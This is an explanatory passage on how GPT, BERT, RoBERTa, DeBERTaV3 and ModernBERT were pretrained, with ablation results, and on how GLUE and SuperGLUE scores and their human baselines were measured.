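OpenAI acknowledged that GPT's generalisation was "still brittle", especially on adversarial inputs and data unlike the training set. GPT made some progress on inference pairs that depend on the meanings of individual words, scoring 83.75% on one such test, about the same as a system with access to WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

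### Where the gains came from

Radford and colleagues tested how much of the pretrained network was useful by copying different numbers of its layers into the task model. Copying only the token vectors helped, and each further layer improved the results, by up to 9% on MultiNLI when they transferred all 12. In ELMo, which kept its pretrained vectors frozen, the upper layer was often less useful than the lower one. The findings are compatible because fine-tuning can adapt a top layer that is too specialised in predicting words.

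Radford and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method. The averages below cover eight datasets, four of which appear in the table.

| Version | Average | CoLA | STS-B | MultiNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT | 74.7 | 45.4 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 56.0 |
| No pretraining | 59.9 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 53.8 |
| No word prediction during fine-tuning | 75.0 | 47.9 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
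| LSTM instead of transformer | 69.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 54.6 |

Removing pretraining lowered the average score the most, by 14.8 points. The drop was 51.1 points on STS-B, which has under 6,000 training examples, but only 6.1 on MultiNLI. A pretrained LSTM beat the transformer without pretraining by 9.2 points on average. With both pretrained, the transformer beat the LSTM by 5.6 points, but this gap is harder to interpret because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had 12. A deeper LSTM might have narrowed it.

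The evidence for the combined objective is weak, since the average score was slightly higher without it. Radford and colleagues concluded that word prediction during fine-tuning helps on larger datasets but not on smaller ones. The results on MultiNLI, QNLI and QQP fit that conclusion, but with word prediction the score on RTE, the smallest of the eight datasets, rose 1.6 points, while the score on SST-2, which has 67,000 examples, fell 0.7.

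### From fine-tuning to prompts

Radford and colleagues also tested the pretrained network without any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". This method was right about 80% of the time. For reading exams, they chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log probability. Scores on these tests rose steadily during pretraining, so the network was learning something about the tasks just by predicting text. It still did worse than a simple baseline on question answering.

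In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* whether a larger model could perform tasks without fine-tuning. They reasoned that web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, and that a model must learn something about those tasks to predict the pages well. Their model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. The summaries barely beat three sentences chosen at random, and their scores fell by 6.4 points when "TL;DR:" was left out. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 reached an F1 of 55, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It answered 4.1% of general factual questions correctly,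 5.3 times as many as the smallest version of the model.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described this technique as prompting and predicted that more data and computation would improve it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the prediction with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They typically put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. GPT-3 scored 87.7% on Story Cloze, slightly above the fine-tuned GPT, and 69.0% on RTE with 32 examples. On the high-school part of RACE it scored 46.8%, below GPT's 57.4%. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning because it usually needs thousands of labelled examples per task, and because a large model can exploit accidental patterns in a narrow training set. With prompting, a developer could switch tasks by changing the prompt,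 without collecting a new training set or storing another copy of the weights.

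## How BERT learns by predicting masked words

GPT's vector for a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In BERT, which Google released four months after GPT, every layer can use the words on both sides. Next-word prediction cannot train such a network, so Devlin and colleagues hid some words and trained the network to fill them in.

### Why a two-way network needs masks

Suppose a transformer with two-way attention had to predict "bank" in "the bank raised rates". An obvious precaution is to stop the position of "bank" from attending to itself. That works with one layer, but with two the word leaks back:

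1. In the first layer, "raised" attends to "bank", so the new vector for "raised" contains some information about "bank".
2. In the second layer, the position of "bank" attends to "raised" and picks up that information.

Devlin and colleagues describe this as each word being able to indirectly "see itself". The network could predict the word by copying it, and would learn very little about language from training. GPT avoids this problem with its left-to-right mask, and ELMo by running its two directions separately.

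BERT takes the word out of the input. A special mask token stands where "bank" was, so the answer cannot reach the prediction however many layers the network has. The exercise resembles the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank test that Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. As a pretraining objective it is called masked language modelling, and training maximises

$$J = \sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

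Here $M$ is the set of positions chosen for prediction, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the whole input after the changes. The network computes each probability from the top layer's vector at position $i$, with a softmax over the vocabulary. It predicts the chosen tokens separately, so if both words of "New York" are missing, it can't use one to predict the other.

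### Which tokens BERT hides

BERT chooses 15% of the tokens at random, but it does not put a mask token in all of those places. For a 512-token input, 15% is about 77 tokens. If "opened" is one of them, three things can happen to it:

| Treatment | Share of chosen tokens | Number in a 512-token input | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with the mask token | 80% | about 61 | The play *mask* on Friday |
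| Replace with a random token | 10% | about 8 | The play carrot on Friday |
| Leave unchanged | 10% | about 8 | The play opened on Friday |

The correct answer is "opened" in every case. The other 435 tokens serve only as context and add nothing to the sum.

BERT uses this mixture because mask tokens never appear in the labelled data used for fine-tuning. A network trained to make predictions only at mask tokens might produce poor vectors for ordinary words. With the mixture, any input token might be wrong or need to be predicted, so the network needs a useful contextual vector at every position. Random replacements affect only 1.5% of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues thought too few to do much harm.

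The mixture made little difference to fine-tuning. The smaller BERT scored 84.2% on MultiNLI with it and 84.3% when every chosen token became a mask token. The mixture helped more with frozen vectors, raising F1 on named entity recognition from 94.0 to 94.9. Fine-tuning can adjust the network to inputs without masks, which is impossible when the network is frozen.

Masking also gives BERT less training signal from the same text, because BERT makes predictions at only 15% of positions, while GPT makes one at almost every position. Devlin and colleagues found that masked training converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right training, but its accuracy on MultiNLI was higher almost from the start. BERT still needed long pretraining, as doubling it from 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps added almost one point on MultiNLI.

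### Next-sentence prediction

BERT has a second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, because inference and question answering depend on how two pieces of text relate, which predicting single words does not directly teach. Each input contains two stretches of text, A and B, usually longer than a sentence. Half the time B follows A in the source, and otherwise it comes from a random place in the corpus. The network has to predict whether B really follows A. For example, "he bought a gallon of milk" could follow "the man went to the store" in a real pair, while "penguins are flightless birds" would be a random passage. BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on this task, probably because a random passage is usually about something else.

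BERT adds two marker tokens to its input. CLS, short for "classification", comes first, and SEP, short for "separator", follows each stretch of text. The network represents every token as the sum of three learned vectors, which stand for the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to A or B. BERT makes the next-sentence prediction from the top layer's vector at CLS, written $C$. CLS can sit at the front because it can attend to the whole input. Unlike GPT, BERT learns its markers during pretraining.

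Training minimizes the sum of the losses from the two tasks. The text was the book corpus that GPT used, about 800 million words, plus 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Each of the million steps processed 256 sequences. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the sequence length, from about 16,000 for 128 tokens to 262,000 for 512. To save time, Devlin and colleagues used 128-token sequences for the first 90% of steps. They used 512-token sequences for the rest so that the network could learn the later position vectors.

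### Two sizes and very small output layers

BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues chose that size to match GPT. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. Pretraining each model took four days, on 16 of Google's TPU chips for BERT-base and 64 for BERT-large.

To classify a text or a pair of texts, the developer adds one matrix $W$, with a row for each label:

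$$P(\text{label}) = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})$$

For the three NLI labels, BERT-base needs 2,304 new numbers, as many as GPT.

SQuAD needs two new vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. The question goes in as text A and the passage as text B. If $T_i$ is the top layer's vector for passage token $i$, then

$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}, \qquad \text{score}(i, j) = S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j \quad (j \ge i)$$

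The end position has a matching formula with $E$ in place of $S$. Training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end, and at test time the system returns the span whose start and end scores have the highest sum. For the passage "The library opened in 1924 and burned down in 1931" and the question "When did the library open?", suppose "1924" scores 6.0 as a start and 5.0 as an end, and "1931" scores 3.5 and 4.0. The span "1924" then gets 11.0, "1931" gets 7.5, and the span from "1924" to "1931" gets 6.0 + 4.0 = 10.0, so the system answers "1924".

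SQuAD 2.0 includes questions without an answer. BERT treats "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at CLS, with the score $S \cdot C + E \cdot C$. It returns a real span only if that span's score is higher by a margin tuned on development data.

BERT set new records on all 11 tasks in the paper, and fine-tuning it for any of them took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU. BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the model several times with different random starting values and kept the run that did best on development data.

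BERT's vectors also work well when frozen. In named entity recognition, fine-tuning BERT-base gave an F1 of 96.4 on development data, while joining the frozen vectors of the top four layers and passing them to a new LSTM gave 96.1. The second-to-last layer alone gave 95.6 and the last layer alone gave 94.9, so in BERT, as in ELMo, the last layer is not the best source of frozen features.

### What BERT's own ablations found

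To find out what each pretraining task contributed, Devlin and colleagues trained variants of BERT-base on the same text and fine-tuned them in the same way. The scores below are on development data.

| Version | MultiNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| No next-sentence task | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left-to-right, no next-sentence task | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
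| The same, with a two-way LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of two-way pretraining. It added 10.1 points on SQuAD and 9.0 on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, but only 1.8 on MultiNLI and 0.5 on sentiment. SQuAD is hard for a left-to-right model because the vector for "1924" cannot include anything that comes after it in the passage. Adding a two-way LSTM during fine-tuning supplied that context and recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points. Two-way context is therefore more useful when the network learns it from the whole pretraining corpus than from labelled examples alone.

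These results also help explain BERT's lead over GPT. On the MultiNLI test set, BERT-base scored 84.6% and GPT scored 82.1%. The left-to-right version of BERT also scored 82.1%, on the development data, even though it trained on about four times as many words as GPT. The extra text alone therefore seems to explain little of BERT's lead.

Removing the next-sentence task lowered BERT's score by 3.5 points on QNLI, in which the system decides whether a sentence answers a question, and by 0.6 points or less on the other four datasets. Later work contradicted this modest evidence that the task helps.

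Larger BERT models were more accurate on every dataset tested. MultiNLI accuracy rose from 77.9% with three layers to 81.9% with six, 84.4% with twelve and 86.6% for BERT-large. MRPC has only about 3,600 training examples, but accuracy on it rose from 79.8% to 87.8%. Earlier tests of larger pretrained networks, including a four-layer ELMo, had given mixed results. Devlin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning explained the difference, because even a small dataset can benefit from a larger pretrained network when the task adds very few new parameters.

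### RoBERTa and longer training

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, retrained BERT with the same architecture and changed the training procedure one part at a time. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained".

Liu and colleagues tested next-sentence prediction and got results that contradicted BERT's original ablation. Their base model scored 84.0% on MultiNLI and 78.7 on SQuAD 2.0 when trained with the task and BERT's paired inputs. It scored 84.7% and 79.7 when trained without the task and with each input drawn from one continuous document. They suggested that the BERT team may have removed the next-sentence loss but kept the paired inputs. Half of the inputs would then still have joined two unrelated passages, leaving less coherent context for predicting words. The model scored lowest with pairs of single sentences, at 82.9% and 76.2, probably because it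 could not learn to use distant context from such short inputs.

Other changes made less difference. BERT's developers made ten masked copies of the corpus before training, so over 40 passes the network was trained on each copy four times. RoBERTa chooses new positions to mask each time it processes a sequence, which raised the SQuAD 2.0 score from 78.3 to 78.7 but lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 84.0%. Processing 2,000 sequences per step instead of 256, with proportionally fewer steps, raised MultiNLI accuracy from 84.7% to 85.2%.

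The large gains came when Liu and colleagues combined these changes in a model the size of BERT-large and trained it for longer. The table gives the approximate number of sequences each model processed (steps multiplied by sequences per step).

| Model | Text | Sequences (millions) | MultiNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Books and Wikipedia | 256 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 81.8 |
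| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 800 | 89.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much | 800 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much | 2,400 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much | 4,000 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

More than half of RoBERTa's improvement over BERT-large on each dataset came without any new text. But the first RoBERTa model processed about three times as many sequences as BERT-large, and all of them were full length. Its 2.4-point lead on MultiNLI therefore reflects both a better training method and much more computation. Ten times as much text added only 0.3 points at the same number of steps. The extra text was also more varied, so the effects of size and variety are hard to separate. The longest run showed no sign of overfitting.

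### DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT

Masked prediction remained in use longer than next-sentence prediction, but later designs changed how much the network learns from each input. DeBERTaV3, which Microsoft introduced in 2021, uses replaced-token detection. A small network fills the masked places with plausible words, for example changing "The play opened on Friday" to "The play closed on Friday". The main network then classifies every token as original or replaced, so it gets a training signal at every position. DeBERTaV3 also uses "disentangled" attention, which represents a token's content and position with separate vectors instead of adding them at the input.

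ModernBERT kept masked prediction and changed much of the rest. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained it on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing. They masked 30% of tokens, because other researchers had found 15% to be too low, and left out next-sentence prediction. The model comes in two sizes, with 149 million and 395 million parameters, and has three main changes to the design:

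- Inputs can have 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT.
- The network rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so attention scores reflect the distance between tokens. BERT instead adds a learned vector for each position.
- Only every third layer lets all tokens attend to one another. In the other layers, each token attends within a window of 128 tokens. For a full-length input, that cuts the number of scores in a layer from about 67 million to 1 million. In trials of up to 100 billion tokens, this worked as well as full attention in every layer.

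Warner and colleagues compared ModernBERT with older encoders on GLUE, on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, and on speed.

| Measure | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3 | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average, base size | 84.7 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| GLUE average, large size | 85.2 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| BEIR with one vector per text, base size | 38.9 | 37.7 | 20.2 | 41.6 |
| Thousands of tokens per second, base size | 180 | 180 | 70 | 148 |

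The speeds are for 512-token inputs on one consumer graphics card. ModernBERT was clearly better than DeBERTaV3 at search and about twice as fast, but its GLUE lead at the base size is doubtful. DeBERTaV3 scored higher on four of the eight datasets. ModernBERT's higher average comes from leads of 3.6 points on RTE and 2.7 on MRPC. Warner and colleagues had fine-tuned it on MultiNLI before fine-tuning it on those two datasets, the method that also raised GPT's RTE score. They took the older models' scores from other papers, which may not have used the same procedure.

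The pretraining text differed too. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) removed that difference in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* by training a French ModernBERT on the same dataset as two existing French encoders, one built like RoBERTa and one like DeBERTaV3. All three models are base-sized.

| Design | Named entities (F1) | Question answering (F1) | Review sentiment | Paraphrase | Inference | GPU-hours |
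|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.0 | 80.4 | 95.1 | 92.0 | 81.8 | 2,100 |
| ModernBERT | 92.0 | 81.3 | 95.2 | 92.8 | 83.3 | 1,300 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 93.4 | 83.0 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 84.8 | 2,700 |

The DeBERTaV3 design scored highest on all five tasks, leading by 1.4 to 1.7 points on named entity recognition, question answering and inference. It made one pass through the data, compared with about three for ModernBERT, so it learned more from the same text, although it used twice as much computing time. Part of ModernBERT's speed comes from software optimisations that DeBERTaV3 lacked at the time. The comparison can't separate the effects of DeBERTaV3's attention mechanism and its training task, since both differ from ModernBERT's.

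Antoun and colleagues also tried a larger and more carefully filtered dataset, which made ModernBERT improve faster but hardly changed its final scores. ModernBERT was harder to fine-tune. Some of its question-answering runs failed to converge, which did not happen with the older designs.

### Masked or causal pretraining

Since 2018, developers have trained far larger models by causal language modelling, and some of these, after adaptation, give better text vectors than BERT-style encoders. That could be because causal training is better or because the models are bigger. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, using 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. In the main comparison, masked and causal models had the same architecture and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The researchers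 then fine-tuned all of them with two-way attention, in more than 15,000 runs.

The models in the table have 610 million parameters and were pretrained for 42,000 steps. Masked training hid 40% of the tokens. The last model was trained causally for the first 10,000 steps and with masking for the remaining 32,000.

| Pretraining | MultiNLI | SQuAD (F1) | Named entities (average F1) | Search (average) |
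|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal only | 75.5 | 69.4 | 92.7 | 76.2 |
| Masked only | 82.6 | 77.8 | 92.2 | 79.6 |
| Causal, then masked | 83.8 | 79.2 | 93.1 | 79.9 |

Masked training scored 7.1 points higher than causal training on MultiNLI and 8.4 points higher on SQuAD. It did not score higher on named entity recognition, where nearby words are often enough to determine the answer. The MultiNLI and SQuAD scores are lower than BERT's, partly because fine-tuning stopped after at most 1,000 steps.

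The gap may make causal pretraining look weaker than it is, because the causal models first used two-way attention during fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues kept the left-to-right restriction when they fine-tuned their left-to-right model, because removing it made the results worse. Their model scored only 1.8 points below the masked one on MultiNLI, but more than 10 points below it on SQuAD.

After 2,000 training steps, the causal model scored 60.5% on MultiNLI and the masked model 49.4%, but by 10,000 steps the masked model led by 73.4% to 69.8%. A causal model makes a prediction at every token, so it gets more signal from each sequence, but it stops improving sooner. Causal models' fine-tuning scores also depended less on the learning rate than those of masked models.

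The case for combining causal and masked training is weaker than the case for masking. Each setting was pretrained only once, so chance differences between runs could affect the ranking. Among the models with 1 billion parameters, MultiNLI accuracy was 84.3% with 20% masking, 82.4% with 30% and 84.4% with 40%. The masking rate is unlikely to have caused the dip at 30%, which is larger than the 1.2 points that the combined schedule gained. But spending about a quarter of the steps on causal training also raised MultiNLI accuracy by about one point in both the 12,000-step and 22,000-step runs.

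Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also took finished models and trained them with masks for another 22,000 steps. On classification, models that began as causal scored slightly higher than those that had always used masks (88.4% to 87.5%), but they scored lower on question answering (66.6 to 67.7). A developer who already has a causal model can therefore turn it into a competitive encoder. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) uses a similar conversion for text generation, turning causal transformers into masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds.

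In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (May 2026), Touchent and de la Clergerie tried a temporary switch in the other direction, from masked to causal prediction. They trained ModernBERT and its French counterpart causally on biomedical text, then returned to masked prediction for a tenth as many tokens. The comparison models used masks throughout, with the same data and amount of computation. The detour raised the average F1 on eight French tasks from 58.9 to 61.6 for the base size and from 63.0 to 64.2 for the large one. On 11 English tasks it added only 0.3 to 0.8 points. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the English model's original pretraining, which probably already included the biomedical text.

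They then froze parts of the French base model during the causal stage to find out which layers mattered. Freezing the lowest eight layers lowered the average to 59.3, close to the masked-only result, while freezing the middle seven left it at 61.2. The benefit therefore depends on changes in the lower layers, which the return to masked training did not undo. The evidence covers one subject area and models of up to 350 million parameters. Touchent and de la Clergerie also cite a 2025 study by Weller and colleagues, in which causal models still had not caught up with matched encoders after 50 billion further tokens of masked training.

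## Benchmark scores after 2018 and what they measured

The experiments in the GPT and BERT papers mostly compare variants of one system. Researchers in 2018 and 2019 relied on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combines nine datasets into one score, to rank different systems. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it from existing English datasets of very different sizes. They expected models trained from scratch to struggle on the small ones, which would favour systems that use knowledge learned elsewhere. Developers upload their systems' predictions to a website, which scores them and publishes a ranking.

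### Nine tasks in one number

OpenAI had already tested GPT on eight of the nine datasets. The ninth, WNLI, tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. Microsoft gives the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. WNLI replaces the pronoun with one of its possible referents and asks whether the new sentence follows from the original.

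The website first averages the measures within each task and then averages the nine tasks:

$$\mathrm{GLUE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9}\left(\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t} s_{t,i}\right)$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of measures for task $t$, and $s_{t,i}$ is the system's score on measure $i$. On QQP, for example, BERT-large had an accuracy of 89.3% and an F1 of 72.1, so QQP contributes 80.7. Because every task has the same weight, one more correct answer on WNLI, which has 146 test examples, adds 0.08 points to the overall score, while one more on QQP, which has 391,000, makes no visible difference.

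The units differ too. CoLA, the test of whether a sentence is grammatical, uses the Matthews correlation because its two labels are not equally common:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the sentences that the system correctly accepts and correctly rejects. $FP$ counts the ungrammatical sentences it accepts, and $FN$ counts the grammatical ones it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are grammatical, and a system gets 63 of those right but only 15 of the other 30. Its accuracy is 78%, but its correlation is (63 × 15 − 15 × 7) / 1,898 = 0.44, which GLUE reports as 44. Uninformed guessing gives a correlation of about zero.

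### ELMo, GPT and BERT side by side

Devlin and colleagues put the main systems in one table. The ELMo system is a GLUE baseline that passes ELMo's vectors to a bidirectional LSTM with attention. The "earlier best" column lists the highest score before GPT on each dataset, whichever system achieved it.

| Dataset | Training examples | ELMo with LSTM | Earlier best | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
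|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 392,000 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 392,000 | 76.1 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 363,000 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 73.3 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
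| MRPC | 3,500 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 56.8 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| **Average** | | **71.0** | **74.0** | **75.1** | **79.6** | **82.1** |

ELMo ranks last partly because Wang and colleagues tested it in one general system that they did not tune for each task, whereas the earlier records include ensembles and systems built for a single dataset.

BERT-large's lead over GPT is biggest where labelled data is scarce. It averages 10.7 points on the four datasets with fewer than 10,000 training examples and 3.8 on the four larger ones. CoLA (15.1 points) and RTE (14.1) account for almost half of the overall lead. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, since the lead on MRPC is only half the lead on CoLA, a larger dataset. CoLA is scored by correlation and RTE by accuracy, so a point on one is not equivalent to a point on the other.

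BERT-base leads GPT by 4.5 points on average. Size is unlikely to be the reason, since the two models are nearly equal in size, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of two-way attention. BERT also trained on more text and, by Devlin and colleagues' figures, with four times as many words per step. They chose a learning rate for each task, whereas GPT used the same rate for all tasks. Their left-to-right version of BERT provides a cleaner test of two-way attention.

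### Why the official scores are lower

In Devlin and colleagues' table, GPT scored 75.1 on GLUE and BERT-large scored 82.1, but on the GLUE leaderboard they scored 72.8 and 80.5. Most of the difference comes from WNLI, a task the table excludes. WNLI has only 634 training examples, and its development set reuses some training sentences with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training data gets those wrong. Always answering "not entailed" gives 65.1% accuracy on the test set, and at the time no trained system had beaten that.

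The two averages also differ in how they count the remaining tasks. Devlin and colleagues count MultiNLI's two test sets as separate columns and use one measure each for QQP, MRPC and STS-B. For BERT-large, leaving out WNLI raises the average by 1.9 points, and the other changes lower it by 0.4.

WNLI also inflated BERT's official lead over GPT. The BERT team made no real attempt at the task and submitted the most common label for every pair, which scored 65.1%. GPT scored 53.4%, according to *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019). That difference accounts for 1.3 of the 7.7 points between the official scores, so the 7.0-point lead in the table is a fairer measure.

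### The human estimate and how models passed it

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated that people would score 87.1 on GLUE. They hired crowdworkers, who practised on 20 examples of a task and qualified if they got at least 65% right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test examples per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority answer usually counted as the human answer.

People beat BERT-large on six of the nine tasks, with the largest margins on WNLI (30.8 points) and RTE (23.5). They lost on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. Their largest loss was on QQP, where their F1 was 59.5 and BERT's was 72.1. This is weak evidence that BERT understood the questions better, because BERT could learn from 364,000 labelled pairs what the dataset's creators counted as equivalent, and Nangia and Bowman could not find concise instructions that matched those labels.

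They therefore rescored people and BERT on the examples where all five workers agreed. The human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This favours people somewhat, because it removes the examples they disagreed on. In a separate test, fine-tuning BERT on at most 500 examples per task cut its score to 68.5. Much of its strength on GLUE thus depended on having far more labelled examples than the workers did.

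On May 24, 2019, the best GLUE score was 83.9. Two weeks later Microsoft's MT-DNN, a model that starts from BERT-large and trains on all the GLUE tasks together, reached 87.6 and passed the human estimate. The main advance was a new method for WNLI, which compared the pronoun with each candidate referent and raised accuracy on the 146 test examples from 65.1% to 89.0%. This added 2.7 points to the average. Without that gain, MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9, below the human estimate.

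GLUE also has a diagnostic set that does not count towards the average. It consists of 1,100 inference examples that experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation. It is scored with a three-label version of the Matthews correlation, and six language-processing researchers scored 80 on a sample of it. By July 2019 the best model average on GLUE was 88.4, above the human estimate, but the best model score on the diagnostic set was 42. The two human scores are not directly comparable, because experts took the diagnostic test and crowdworkers took the main one, but the 38-point gap between researchers and models on the diagnostic set is hard to attribute to that difference alone.

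### SuperGLUE

To build *SuperGLUE*, a harder benchmark, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) started with about 30 proposed tasks. They removed those with unsuitable licences or formats and tried the rest on BERT and on people. They then dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without extensive training. Eight tasks remained, including RTE and the pronoun task, the two hardest in GLUE. Several others use longer texts, such as whole paragraphs.

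BERT-large averaged 69.0, or 71.5 after extra fine-tuning on related datasets, while people averaged 89.8. The gap was about 20 points partly because the researchers kept tasks on which BERT did poorly and people did well. The benchmark was a good target for new models, but the gap was a poor estimate of how far BERT was from human ability in general.

The gap closed in less than two years. RoBERTa scored 84.6 and Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 89.3, according to a presentation of *DeBERTa*. Endicott reports in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* that Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on January 5, 2021. A day later Microsoft took the lead with DeBERTa, which scored 89.9 as a single model with 1.5 billion parameters and 90.3 as an ensemble. Microsoft added that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.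 Samuel Bowman, who worked on both benchmarks, told VentureBeat in *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* (2021) that SuperGLUE could detect little further progress.

### Were the models better than humans?

By 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE's. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues investigated how benchmark creators had measured the human baselines in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). The table combines their data with BERT's original scores. "Best system" is the highest score on each task among the five systems with the highest overall averages.

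| Task | What the system decides | BERT-large | Best system | People | Test examples people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 77.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 100 of 3,245 |
| CB | Whether a text implies a clause it contains | 75.7 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 100 of 250 |
| COPA | The likelier cause or effect of an event | 70.6 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100 of 500 |
| MultiRC | Which answers about a paragraph are true | 70.0 | 89.6 | 81.8 | All 166 |
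| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a statement about a news story | 72.0 | 96.4 | 91.7 | All 10,000 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 71.6 | 96.0 | 93.6 | 500 of 3,000 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 69.5 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 300 of 1,400 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 64.3 | 98.6 | 100.0 | All 146 |

The best systems were ahead of humans on five of the eight tasks, but some of the human samples are too small for fine comparisons. An accuracy of 89% on 100 random questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 3.4-point lead on BoolQ could be mostly due to which questions people happened to get. A 3-point error on BoolQ would also shift the human average across the eight tasks by 0.4 points, nearly as much as DeBERTa's 0.5-point lead.

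The benchmarks also combined people's answers in different ways. Most took a majority vote, but WiC averaged the scores of four individuals, who got between 79% and 82%. If five people were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 94% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a majority vote could still have raised WiC's human baseline. The baselines that used majority votes probably overstate what one typical worker would score.

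Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the tasks that SuperGLUE's creators tested themselves. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the weak human scores, which is plausible, but they did not test this by paying people more.

More damaging are the mistakes they found in the answer keys, because a person who reasons correctly then loses points:

- A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The official answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad is "true".
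- One MultiRC question lists both "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass" as possible answers, and the key marks only the first as correct.
- In a CB dialogue, a speaker doubts that anyone has made a film of certain books and asks whether the other person agrees. The key treats this as proof that no film exists.

A system can still match incorrect labels if the labeling errors follow a pattern. In CB, according to Tedeschi and colleagues, a clause after "don't think" is usually labeled "false". A fine-tuned model can learn that rule from the training examples, while a careful reader would often answer "unknown". Other datasets contain similar shortcuts.

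Some items may have no single correct answer. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six WiC pairs, and the majority disagreed with the official label on three of them. Eighteen of the 25 thought "picture" had the same sense in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but the official label is "different". The researchers selected these six pairs and found the other errors by looking for problem cases, so their examples show that the answer keys contain mistakes but not how common they are.

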